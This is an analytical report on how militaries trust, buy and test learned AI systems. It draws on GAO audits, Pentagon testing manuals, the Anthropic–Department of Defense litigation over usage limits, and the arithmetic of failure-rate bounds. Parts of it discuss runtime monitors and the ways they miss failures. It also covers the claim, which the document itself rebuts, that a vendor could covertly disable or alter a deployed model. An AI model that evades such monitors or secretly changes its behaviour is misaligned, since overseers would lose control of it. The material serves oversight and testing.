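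There is less evidence from outside the United States. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defense practitioners, lawyers and people leading AI adoption, and lists technological limits and legal accountability among the obstacles to using AI in battlefield command. Such interviews can identify concerns but not measure how common they are. Captain Martin Crilly of the British Army is much more confident in AI, writing in *Leading in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced systems already make logical decisions "significantly faster and more accurately than humans."

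Lushenko cites a study of senior British officers as evidence that they weigh AI much as Americans do, although the study's title refers to human augmentation rather than AI. He considers surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers more descriptive than experimental and says they do not address trust in human-machine teams. The Chinese and Russian participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were urban members of the general public.

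### Will officers trust machines too much?

Many specialists expect officers to rely too heavily on AI. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats unchecked automation bias as a leading risk of AI in national security, where it could contribute to accidents and even unintended conflict. Kahn and colleagues give reasons to expect this bias from officers in particular. Combat rewards speed, so officers have a motive to hand decisions over to a system. They may also be well aware of their own limits under pressure, while few have the technical training to recognize the system's limits.

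Lushenko's findings suggest the opposite, since the officers in those surveys attached many conditions to their trust. But the disagreement is about behavior, which a survey about trust cannot settle. In the West Point experiment, the cadets' overall trust score was almost the same as the public's (0.61 against 0.59), yet the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. In the regression, people who said they trusted AI more were not detectably more likely to follow its wrong advice.

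The public and cadets did differ on a narrower question, whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, it was 7 points lower. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more likely to call it dangerous, and a single number for "trust" doesn't show any of these differences.

The West Point experiment is the most direct evidence in the dispute, and it supports the view that future officers can be suitably wary. But the cadets had only ten rounds with advisers that had no track record, and the advice was wrong in many of them, so nothing in the experiment would have made them complacent. It does not show how they would behave after months with a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more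 automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) draws on related work to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

The experiment also covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. Another kind is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst stops scanning an image because the detector has marked nothing. That error may well be more common with a detector that misses cars under trees.

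Researchers cannot score reliance on planning tools the way they score reliance on tools that classify an airplane as friendly or hostile, because a plan's outcome does not show whether the plan was a good choice. Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. To measure whether a staff relies too heavily on a language model's proposed course of action, researchers will first have to decide how much reliance would have been right.

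The two camps may also be describing different times. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that overconfidence in a technology can be followed by periods when people trust it less than they should. If so, a 2023 survey is a poor guide to what officers think at the end of 2026, after three years of rapid improvement in AI.

### What officers learn, and who counts as an expert

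West Point gives every cadet some instruction in AI. Kahn and colleagues quote the academy's claim that all cadets develop core skills in working with AI and computing tools. The theme of its 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine." More than half of the cadets in the experiment were studying science or engineering. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand their capabilities and limits and to guard against automation bias.

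Such courses have not been proven to improve calibration, meaning the match between how far people trust a system and how well it works. In Lushenko's 2023 survey, officers with more education trusted AI less, while in the podcast Lushenko said that cadets can be trained to trust machine-supervised warfare more. Neither more trust nor less is an improvement in itself, because, as the philosopher Adam Henschke said on the same podcast, how much people trust something is separate from whether it deserves their trust. A course that made every officer more suspicious of every system would reduce automation bias, but it would also lead officers to underuse systems that work well.

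The most promising training probably has people check outputs for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best design tactics against automation bias encourage critical engagement and independent verification. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A detector's operators might therefore benefit more from an afternoon spent comparing its marks with the ground truth, including in unfamiliar terrain, than from a short briefing on how neural networks work. To test that idea, a service could randomly assign some units to the exercise and then measure how well all the units, trained or not, predict the detector's errors.

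Few officials need to become AI specialists if they can find one to ask. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Department of Defense, which had invested billions of dollars in AI, could not fully identify the people in its AI workforce or the positions that required AI skills. The department had defined some AI work roles but had not set up a qualification program or decided who would record those roles in its personnel systems, and it had no timeline for finishing this work. Two years earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had named the department's shortage of AI talent as one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025.

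GAO made three recommendations, and the department partly agreed with each. In August 2024, the department said it would finish coding the work roles by September 2026 and complete a related set of changes by the end of March 2027, but needed more money to carry out the plan in full. By September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. Two recommendations were still open, and GAO considered the third only partly addressed. The department's terms for AI staff were also unsettled, with "digital talent" and "innovation workforce" both used in the same plan. In September 2025, a program manager negotiating for the vehicle detector had no complete department-wide record to search for someone who could judge how well its Selwyn score predicted its performance in Utah.

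## What goes wrong when a learned system is bought like ordinary software?

Under a contract for ordinary software, the government usually writes down what the program must do, the vendor delivers it, the government tests and accepts it, and the vendor then fixes defects for a maintenance fee. This relies on a written specification, because a defect is a departure from it. A learned system has no complete specification, so it can meet every term of the contract and still not do the job.

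GAO's April 2026 review contains the most detailed evidence on how American agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth, analyzed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. Four of the 13 acquisitions were military: Maven, which marks possible targets in imagery for people to assess; Project Linchpin; Cyclops, a targeting aid for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle; and NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot. The auditors picked these four for variety from a classified list of more than 200 military AI activities, so the sample shows what kinds of problems occur but not how often. Much of the evidence also comes from officials describing their own programs.

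### The vehicle detector under a software contract

Suppose the government buys the vehicle detector like ordinary software, with a contract that requires it to find 90% of vehicles. The vendor tests it on held-back images from Selwyn, it finds 91%, and the contracting officer accepts it.

The requirement has no limit on false alarms, so a vendor could reach 90% by lowering the minimum score until the detector marked large numbers of rocks as vehicles. The requirement also leaves out where the detector has to work, and adding some Utah images to the test would not necessarily fix that. If the test contained 900 vehicles from Selwyn and 100 from Utah, a detector that found 855 in Selwyn and 45 in Utah would pass with 900 of 1,000, despite missing more than half of the vehicles in Utah.

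A few months later the unit moves to terrain like Utah's and asks the vendor to fix the misses. The vendor can reply that the detector has no defect, since it does what it did on the day of acceptance, and that adapting it is new work at a new price. The government can't easily take the work elsewhere, because it received only the model's parameters, not the training images or training code. The retrained detector is a different model, but the contract may not provide for another acceptance test.

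By the standards of ordinary software, nobody in this example has done anything wrong.

### Terms that suit a learned system

A better requirement would list the terrains, seasons and image resolutions where the detector must work. For each one, it would set a minimum share of vehicles found and a maximum number of false marks per square kilometer, with no averaging across them. This makes testing more expensive. If a detector finds 90% of 50 vehicles in one kind of terrain, its true rate could plausibly be about 8 percentage points higher or lower. With 400 vehicles the margin shrinks to about 3 points, but someone has to photograph and mark 400 vehicles in every terrain.

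The government also needs test images that the vendor has never seen. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued guidance on buying AI. As GAO summarizes it, agencies that run independent evaluations should use data that the vendor cannot access and that are as similar as possible to what the system will encounter in use. A vendor can spoil a secret test set without seeing it, by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. A contract can prevent this by limiting attempts and reserving fresh images for each new model.

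Rights to data are harder to negotiate. Officials who run some of the more established programs told GAO that the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. The experiment by Fang and colleagues gives that advice some support. When their four detector designs were trained on New Zealand images and tested in Utah, the best scored 19% higher than the worst. Training on Utah images improved every design's score by more than that. In that case, a buyer would have done better with local images and a mediocre design than with the best design and no local images.

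A contract has to treat several kinds of "data" separately: the training images, the corrections that operators make, the trained model and the marks it produces. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess storm damage from aerial images, and later found that it could not share the results with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff on data rights and still wanted more training. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes tensions between the department and AI developers in the last quarter of 2025 over intellectual property and how the government may use their systems.

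A company that sells a large language model is unlikely to hand over its training data, and few agencies could retrain the model if it did. An agency can instead secure more modest but useful rights, such as the right to keep its prompts from the vendor, to get notice before the vendor replaces a model, and to keep using a version it has tested. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, limited vendors' access to chat data in the terms for its chatbot platform.

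The contract should also set a price for retraining, specify what triggers it, and require a new test afterward. Someone has to monitor the system in use to know when retraining is due. Another FEMA program, which used generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, bought its system through an existing contract to meet its deadlines. Officials then found they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. GSA repeatedly runs the same tests on the leading models, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

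GAO concludes that buying AI as a service is often preferable to buying it as a product. A service suits a system that needs continuing work, and officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample said the vendor's service affected performance more than the algorithm did. But one of GAO's reasons, that AI systems learn continuously from experience, is weak. It follows a definition in federal law, but it doesn't fit the vehicle detector, which will mark the thousandth image of Utah no better than the first. The detector needs monitoring because the terrain and the targets change.

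The distinction affects what people buy. A program manager who expects the detector to improve with experience, as a new analyst would, may see no reason to pay for retraining. A service contract also risks leaving the agency with nothing it can run when the contract ends.

### Maven's early contracts

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now manages Maven, which the military has used in combat. Agency officials told GAO that the Department of Defense first funded the program without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Vendors were supposed to work in short cycles and deliver something every week, but the contracts had no clear requirements, so the officials could not hold vendors to those deliveries.

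Follow-on contracts had increasingly specific requirements for AI and more detailed terms on who owned the data. At the time of GAO's review, officials were adding metrics and performance requirements for the models before awarding further contracts. They had also begun giving several vendors relatively small contracts so they could test each product before committing to a larger purchase. Computer scientists, testers, security specialists and product managers now advise together on the main decisions.

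Maven is not a clear example of a learned system being bought like ordinary software, because its early contracts lacked the written requirements that a buyer of ordinary software would have insisted on. The contracts therefore fell short of the standards for both kinds of system. Officials said they left the requirements out to move faster.

Starting with loose requirements had some merit. When a technology is new, nobody knows what detection rate is achievable, and a number picked too early may be trivial or impossible to meet. Small trial contracts deal with this fairly well because they let the government find out what vendors can do before it fixes the requirement. GAO reports no performance figures from before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the new terms produced better models.

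### What it costs to keep a model running

Officials from Project Linchpin told GAO that government buyers often underestimate the cost of AI because they count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure it needs while it is in use. The officials also said that programs struggle to forecast the price of cloud services and computing power because they are used to buying hardware.

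The vehicle detector would have many such costs. It needs computing power for every image it processes and storage for the images it might later train on. People have to mark new images, engineers have to retrain the model, and testers have to evaluate each new version. A program that budgeted only for the first model could run out of money when the unit moved and needed a second model. The unit would then have to use a detector it had reason to doubt or go without one.

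Licenses can cost even more. Officials working on the XM-30's targeting aid said vendors had proposed fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, that would have come to more than $500 million a year. Over 20 years, the fees would have added about $6 million to the cost of each vehicle. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper kind of license.

Nobody accepted this offer, so it shows what a vendor hoped to charge, not what such a system costs. GAO doesn't report what the fee would have covered. A fee that included retraining and testing for each new theater would be easier to defend than one that only licensed the Army to run an unchanging model. Either way, the Army would have had little bargaining power once it had built a vehicle around one company's targeting aid, which is a good reason to settle license terms before choosing the vendor.

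GSA instead paid for its chatbots by use, because it did not expect most employees to use them much. This would be awkward for a combat vehicle, because the more a unit trained, the more it would pay.

### Lessons that nobody had to write down

Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. OMB's guidance calls for agencies to share what they learn, including contract language, through an online repository that GSA develops. But the Department of Defense, GSA, and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and their policies as of September 2025 did not require it. Maven's experience with requirements would have been useful to other programs years before auditors published it.

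FEMA's damage-assessment model shows how an agency can lose what its staff know about a system's weaknesses. Officials noticed that the model had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They understood distribution shift, but they told only the vendor and kept no record of what they had said, so the agency would have lost that knowledge when they changed jobs. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and staff elsewhere in the country could use the same contract without knowing about the problem. FEMA has since retired the system.

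The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's recommendation that it require officials to collect such lessons and submit them to the repository.

Central guidance was also late. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024) examined the CDAO, the office responsible for the department's AI policy. The deputy secretary of defense had ordered a directive setting out the CDAO's authority by June 1, 2022, but two years after that deadline the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination the directive needed and a shortage of staff to publish it. Both the CDAO and the department's chief information officer's staff told the inspectors that the missing policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities.

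The inspectors had also planned to examine how the CDAO bought AI, but they narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy after finding how far behind those were, and left purchasing for a possible later review. Their findings therefore help explain why a program manager might have had nobody to turn to for model contract terms, but they are not evidence that the CDAO's own contracts were bad. By the time the evaluation appeared in November 2024, the CDAO had completed an overdue plan for carrying out its AI strategy, but the directive and the instruction were still outstanding.

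### Who decides what a model is fit for?

A contract can also restrict what the buyer does with a model. In 2026, restrictions of this kind led to a legal dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

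According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other things, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the department used its model. In the fall of 2025, the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

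Anthropic's case was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. Anthropic believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That second argument concerns what the law ought to allow, so improving the model would not resolve it. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

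The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military uses its tools. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

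Anthropic had trained Claude and studied its failures, but it could not see the missions. The department knew the missions, and it and its cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. The vendor and the government could also know different things about the vehicle detector. If the vendor prohibited its use in munitions, the government would be foolish to ignore the warning, but after testing the detector thoroughly over the right terrain, the government might have better evidence than the vendor.

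A contract could allow for this by prohibiting a use until the model passes a test both sides agreed on, with a stated error rate. That might have narrowed the disagreement over autonomous weapons, but it would have done much less to narrow the one over surveillance.

Anthropic refused the department's terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designation, in early March, relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, one of the clearest public examples of a senior defense official describing a learned system. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

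Neither warning applies to a model the department has already installed. According to evidence the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The company also cannot update it the way a vendor updates conventional software. It has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. The department later backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

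The memorandum may reflect Michael's misunderstanding of the technology, or it may equally have been written to support a decision already made. Two days after signing it, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", which is odd if Michael believed the company might sabotage a military operation.

The worry about vendor control makes more sense for future models. The department will want new versions of any model it uses, and Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for deploying them within 30 days of public release. Whoever trains the next version decides much of how it behaves. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit relied on this point when it ruled for the department in September. The court noted that Anthropic shapes each version of Claude through training and that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber,"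 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

So the installed model cannot change, but its replacement can differ in ways the vendor chose. The main protection is to test every version before using it. The California court observed that the government had not explained in its record why the department's own tests would fail to catch drift or hidden biases. Such tests can miss things, because no set of prompts covers everything a language model might do. That is a reason for caution about every vendor's models, including those of companies that accept "all lawful uses".

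The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27 the California court set aside one designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The court added that the department was free to choose another vendor. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had made a similar argument to the appeals court in May, saying that the government can choose not to buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs.

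On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 procurement law. The majority held that this law covers a company that manipulates a product to deny some of its functions, whatever the company's motive. It said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

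That could discourage vendors from putting any limits in writing, even purely technical ones. A detector company that knows its product fails over sand would have a reason to leave the warning out of the contract, where the government most needs to see it. The majority's reasoning doesn't require vendors to omit such warnings, since saying where a product works badly doesn't deny the buyer anything, but vendors and their lawyers may still leave them out as a precaution.

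On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Hegseth's January strategy also requires an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, so the department's own testers must find out what each model is fit for.

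## What goes wrong when a learned system is tested like ordinary software?

Nobody can test a program on every possible input, so testers have to infer how it will behave on the rest. With ordinary software, three practices make this reasonably safe. Testers trace each written requirement to at least one test. They check how much of the code those tests ran, since a fault can be in a line that no test reached. After any change, they rerun the old tests to see whether the change broke something.

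These habits work because the code of ordinary software contains the rules the program follows, whereas a learned system has no line of code where a tester can find such a rule. If a tax program ends a deduction at an income of $10,000, a tester can find the line that sets the limit, try incomes of $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001, and be fairly confident about every other income, because the same few lines handle all of them.

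### Requirements, code coverage and old tests

The requirement that the vehicle detector find 90% of vehicles is easy to trace to a test, but the number is only an average, and a contractor can meet it in a way that ruins the product. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing gives the example of a sensor that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contractor's incentives depend on a high detection rate, the contractor will penalize missed attacks heavily in training. The sensor may then raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it, even though it would still pass the test for its detection requirement.

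Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is an almost useless measure of how well a detector of this kind has been tested. A typical detector is a neural network, whose code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one photograph of an empty field runs nearly all of it. Whatever the detector has learned about trucks is in its parameters, which a coverage tool does not examine.

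Researchers are working on ways to measure data coverage instead, for example by counting which combinations of terrain, season and light appear in the test images. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing lists such measures as possible criteria for an adequate test. They are hard to apply because test images that closely resemble the training images reveal little about new conditions, while images that are too different may make the detector fail without teaching testers much. According to the guidebook, measures for comparing a dataset with the expected operating environment are generally lacking, so testers will probably have to rely on expert judgment.

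Rerunning old tests is still worthwhile, but it shows less than it does for ordinary software. Suppose the old detector found 900 of 1,000 vehicles and a retrained one finds 920. The new version may have gained 70 vehicles that the old one missed and lost 50 that the old one found. If most of those 50 are trucks parked under trees, a unit fighting in a forest is worse off. Engineers would have to compare the two versions vehicle by vehicle to notice the pattern. A programmer who sees an old test fail can usually start with the latest edit, but retraining shifts parameters throughout the model, so there is no single edit to inspect.

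Testers of aircraft and artillery also infer how a system will perform between tests, using physics instead of code. An aircraft that handles well at two speeds will usually handle well at the speeds in between, and engineers know that the main exception is near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense, in most cases no comparable theory predicts where a learned system's performance will change sharply. Its weak spots may be scattered through ordinary conditions instead of lying at the edges. Testers who use standard statistical designs choose a set of test points and assume smooth behavior between them, which tends to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. The department advises testers to also search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next.

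Learned systems generalize to some extent. The vehicle detector met its requirement over parts of Selwyn that were not in its training images. But testers have no reliable way to know how different a place can be before that result stops applying.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Without a theory to predict how the system will behave in untested cases, testers rely more on counting trials, and it takes a great many trials to rule out rare failures.

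Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

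After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 100 trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Even a system that fails an average of once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

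Independent trials are hard to get. A drone camera that films one truck at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but a detector that recognizes the truck in the first frame will probably recognize it in the rest. If 3,000 frames come from 30 flights, and the detector tends to work or fail for a whole flight at a time, the tester has only about 30 independent trials. This raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 10%.

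Real flights are scarce. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study of testing in the Air Force, reports that the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year. At one independent trial per mission, 3,000 trials would occupy the whole wing for more than a year and a half. Simulated trials are easier to run, but their results hold only for simulated images. In early 2025, the Department of Defense's guidebook still described simulations as not ready for testing AI in a realistic mission context.

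The bound also applies only to the conditions the trials sampled. Three thousand clean trials over Selwyn do not bound the failure rate over Utah. Making the same claim separately for each of ten combinations of terrain and season would take 30,000 clean trials. If engineers then retrain the detector, the count starts again unless they can show that the new version behaves like the old one.

This arithmetic isn't specific to AI. A missile program limited to 30 test firings faces the same 10% bound. Missile engineers overcome this limit with other evidence, such as the physics of flight and separate tests of each component. Developers of learned systems have some other evidence too. The guidebook describes formal methods, which use mathematics to set a limit on a model's worst errors, but these work only in some cases.

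Another option is to reduce the harm failures cause. The Department of Defense describes a design called runtime assurance, which pairs the learned model with a less capable but more dependable backup. A monitor checks each input as it arrives, for example to see whether it lies outside the range of the training data or whether a tiny change to it would change the model's output. If so, the monitor switches to the backup, which may be a simpler program or a person.

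This makes the system safer, but it does not remove the need for trials. Suppose the model fails once in 100 trials and the program needs a monitor that catches at least 90% of those failures. By the same rule, the tester needs to see the monitor catch about 30 failures without missing one, which would take about 3,000 trials. Testers can provoke failures on purpose, which is much faster, but those failures may be easier or harder for the monitor to catch than the ones that occur in the field.

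### How the mix of test images changes the score

A test can include every relevant condition and still give a misleading score if it includes them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time over farmland and 25% of the time over desert. Testers assemble a set of images that is 90% farmland and 10% desert. The overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 25, or 88%, and the detector passes a requirement of 85%. The unit that receives it spends 20% of its time over farmland and 80% over desert, so the detector's overall accuracy in use is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 25, or 39%.

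The testers made no arithmetical mistake, and with ordinary software their summary would have been a sensible one.

An easy remedy is to report results separately for each type of terrain. If the test report gives 95% for farmland and 25% for desert, any staff officer can work out the 39% for the unit's own area, and a commander might decide to switch the detector off over desert. This only helps with conditions that somebody thought to separate. If the 25% applied to images taken at dusk and nobody had recorded the time of day, the report could not show the poor performance at dusk.

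Maven's accuracy in particular conditions can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The 60% figure therefore depends partly on how much of the data was collected in bad weather, and it is a poor predictor of Maven's accuracy for a unit under low cloud. These figures are at least two years old and may not describe the current system.

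### The Air Force's missile detector

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to about 25%. Defense One reported the test in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

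The 90% in the headline refers to the program's confidence, not its measured accuracy. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the first sensor, so outsiders cannot tell how far performance dropped.

The high confidence is the more worrying number for a tester, and Simpson thought so too. An operator who had hidden every detection with a score below 0.8 would probably still have seen most of the wrong detections. A runtime monitor that relied on the model's confidence would have failed in the same way, which is a good reason for monitors to examine the input as well.

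Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That is plausible, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the public account does not show which of these changes mattered. Defense One calls the change "subtle", which understates it, because a missile looks quite different from the side than from above. The article also suggests that militaries struggle with brittle systems because they have plenty of overhead imagery but little of other kinds. That doesn't fit this case very well, because the program failed on the overhead view.

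Testing also worked in this episode, because someone tried the program on a second sensor and found the problem while the program was still experimental. Testers who thought of it as ordinary software might have stopped after the first sensor, because the program had done what its developers said it would.

Little more has become public. Air Force Times retold the case in 2026 but reported no later results for the program. It also described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson had been talking about a test. The case concerns one prototype from five years ago, with no published images, sample size or definition of "accurate". The vehicle-detector experiment by Fang and colleagues is better evidence of how moving a detector affects its performance, because they published their numbers and tested four designs on the same images. The Air Force case adds a military example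 and a warning about confidence scores.

### Where Pentagon doctrine has changed

When Simpson spoke, the Air Force had no established way to test such a program. It later asked the National Academies for advice. The resulting committee report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the service had tested its AI mostly with improvised procedures. One speaker told the committee that Air Force testers were "not classically trained" for this kind of work.

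The National Academies committee traced much of the difficulty to the traditional testing process, which is designed to end. A system that fails developmental or operational testing goes back a step, and one that passes both goes to the force. Testing and development are complete once the system can perform all its missions. The committee concluded that this process had worked well for most Air Force weapons over about 70 years but fails for AI, because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions that were not in its training data.

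They recommend a cycle instead. The service would monitor the model in use, record the sensor data whenever the model behaved unexpectedly, retrain it on those recordings, and test the new version on both the old conditions and the new ones. Some makers of self-driving cars collect hard cases with little effort by saving data whenever the human driver and the software disagree. The Air Force could do something similar by saving the cases where analysts correct a detector's marks. But a forward base in a war may lack the fast data connection that car companies can usually count on, and may have no way to send its imagery home.

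The Department of Defense adopted much of this thinking in its operational-test manual of December 2024. The manual states that AI systems, unlike conventional ones, derive their decision logic from training data. It tells testers to consider that training twice on the same data may produce two different models. Program managers must set criteria for retesting a system after it is fielded, and testers must support ways to detect changes in the incoming data and to revert to an earlier version. The independent test set is supposed to grow over time. Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit on smaller hardware, so a unit should not assume that the detector on its drone performs like the one that passed its tests on a server.

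Other parts of the manual are closer to the software assumption. They describe developers repeating the training phase until the model "reaches the required performance metrics". Repairing ordinary software until it passes is sound because each repair removes a known fault, but when developers retrain a learned system until it passes, some of the improvement may be luck.

Suppose a detector is required to find 90% of vehicles but truly finds 88%. On a test with 400 vehicles, it has about a 12% chance of scoring 90% or more. If developers train ten versions, each with the same true rate, and test each on 400 fresh vehicles, there is roughly a 70% chance that at least one passes. The main protection against this, which the manual includes, is a separate test set that developers never see. It works only if testers use it sparingly and treat a narrow pass after many attempts with suspicion. The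 manual also calls for statistical significance but sets no sample size, so each program must decide how much evidence is enough.

The manual also has a narrow scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples, as the vehicle detector did. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy by trial and error, even though the department's guidebook lists electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons among its uses. A separate Department of Defense (2025) guidebook, completed that September, covers developmental testing of autonomous systems.

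The Department of Defense breaks most clearly with the software assumption in its February 2025 guidebook on AI, where it concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Comprehensive testing here means being able to describe the conditions a system will work in and to infer results between test points and somewhat beyond them. It doesn't mean trying every input, which was never possible. The Department also wants testers to find out whether a system reached a good decision for valid reasons, because a good outcome in one test is weak evidence about the next. On the testing office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department says more mildly that comprehensive testing has "become challenging".

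Some learned systems update themselves in use, but the vehicle detector does not. The guidebook goes too far when it treats continuous retraining as the normal way to use these systems and declares fixed test configurations obsolete. The National Academies also go too far when they list continuous learning as a major difference between AI and other systems. If the detector's accuracy falls over Utah, a tester who believes it has been learning will look for a change in the model, but the change is in the images. The advice to keep testing after fielding is right whether or not a system learns in use.

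### Guidance is optional, and much binding policy is still linear

Program managers do not have to follow the guidebook, so GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examines only the policies that bind programs. The report covers weapon testing in general, not AI, and compares the department's policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product, and keep asking users for feedback.

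The policies for software programs and urgent purchases reflected some of this, but those for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapon spending largely did not. A program would therefore have to plan for repeated testing if it bought the vehicle detector as software, but might not if it bought the same detector inside a new combat vehicle. GAO also found that "Test and Evaluation as a Continuum", the approach the AI guidebook builds on, was neither in policy nor in use across the department. Officials had drafted changes but had not yet issued them.

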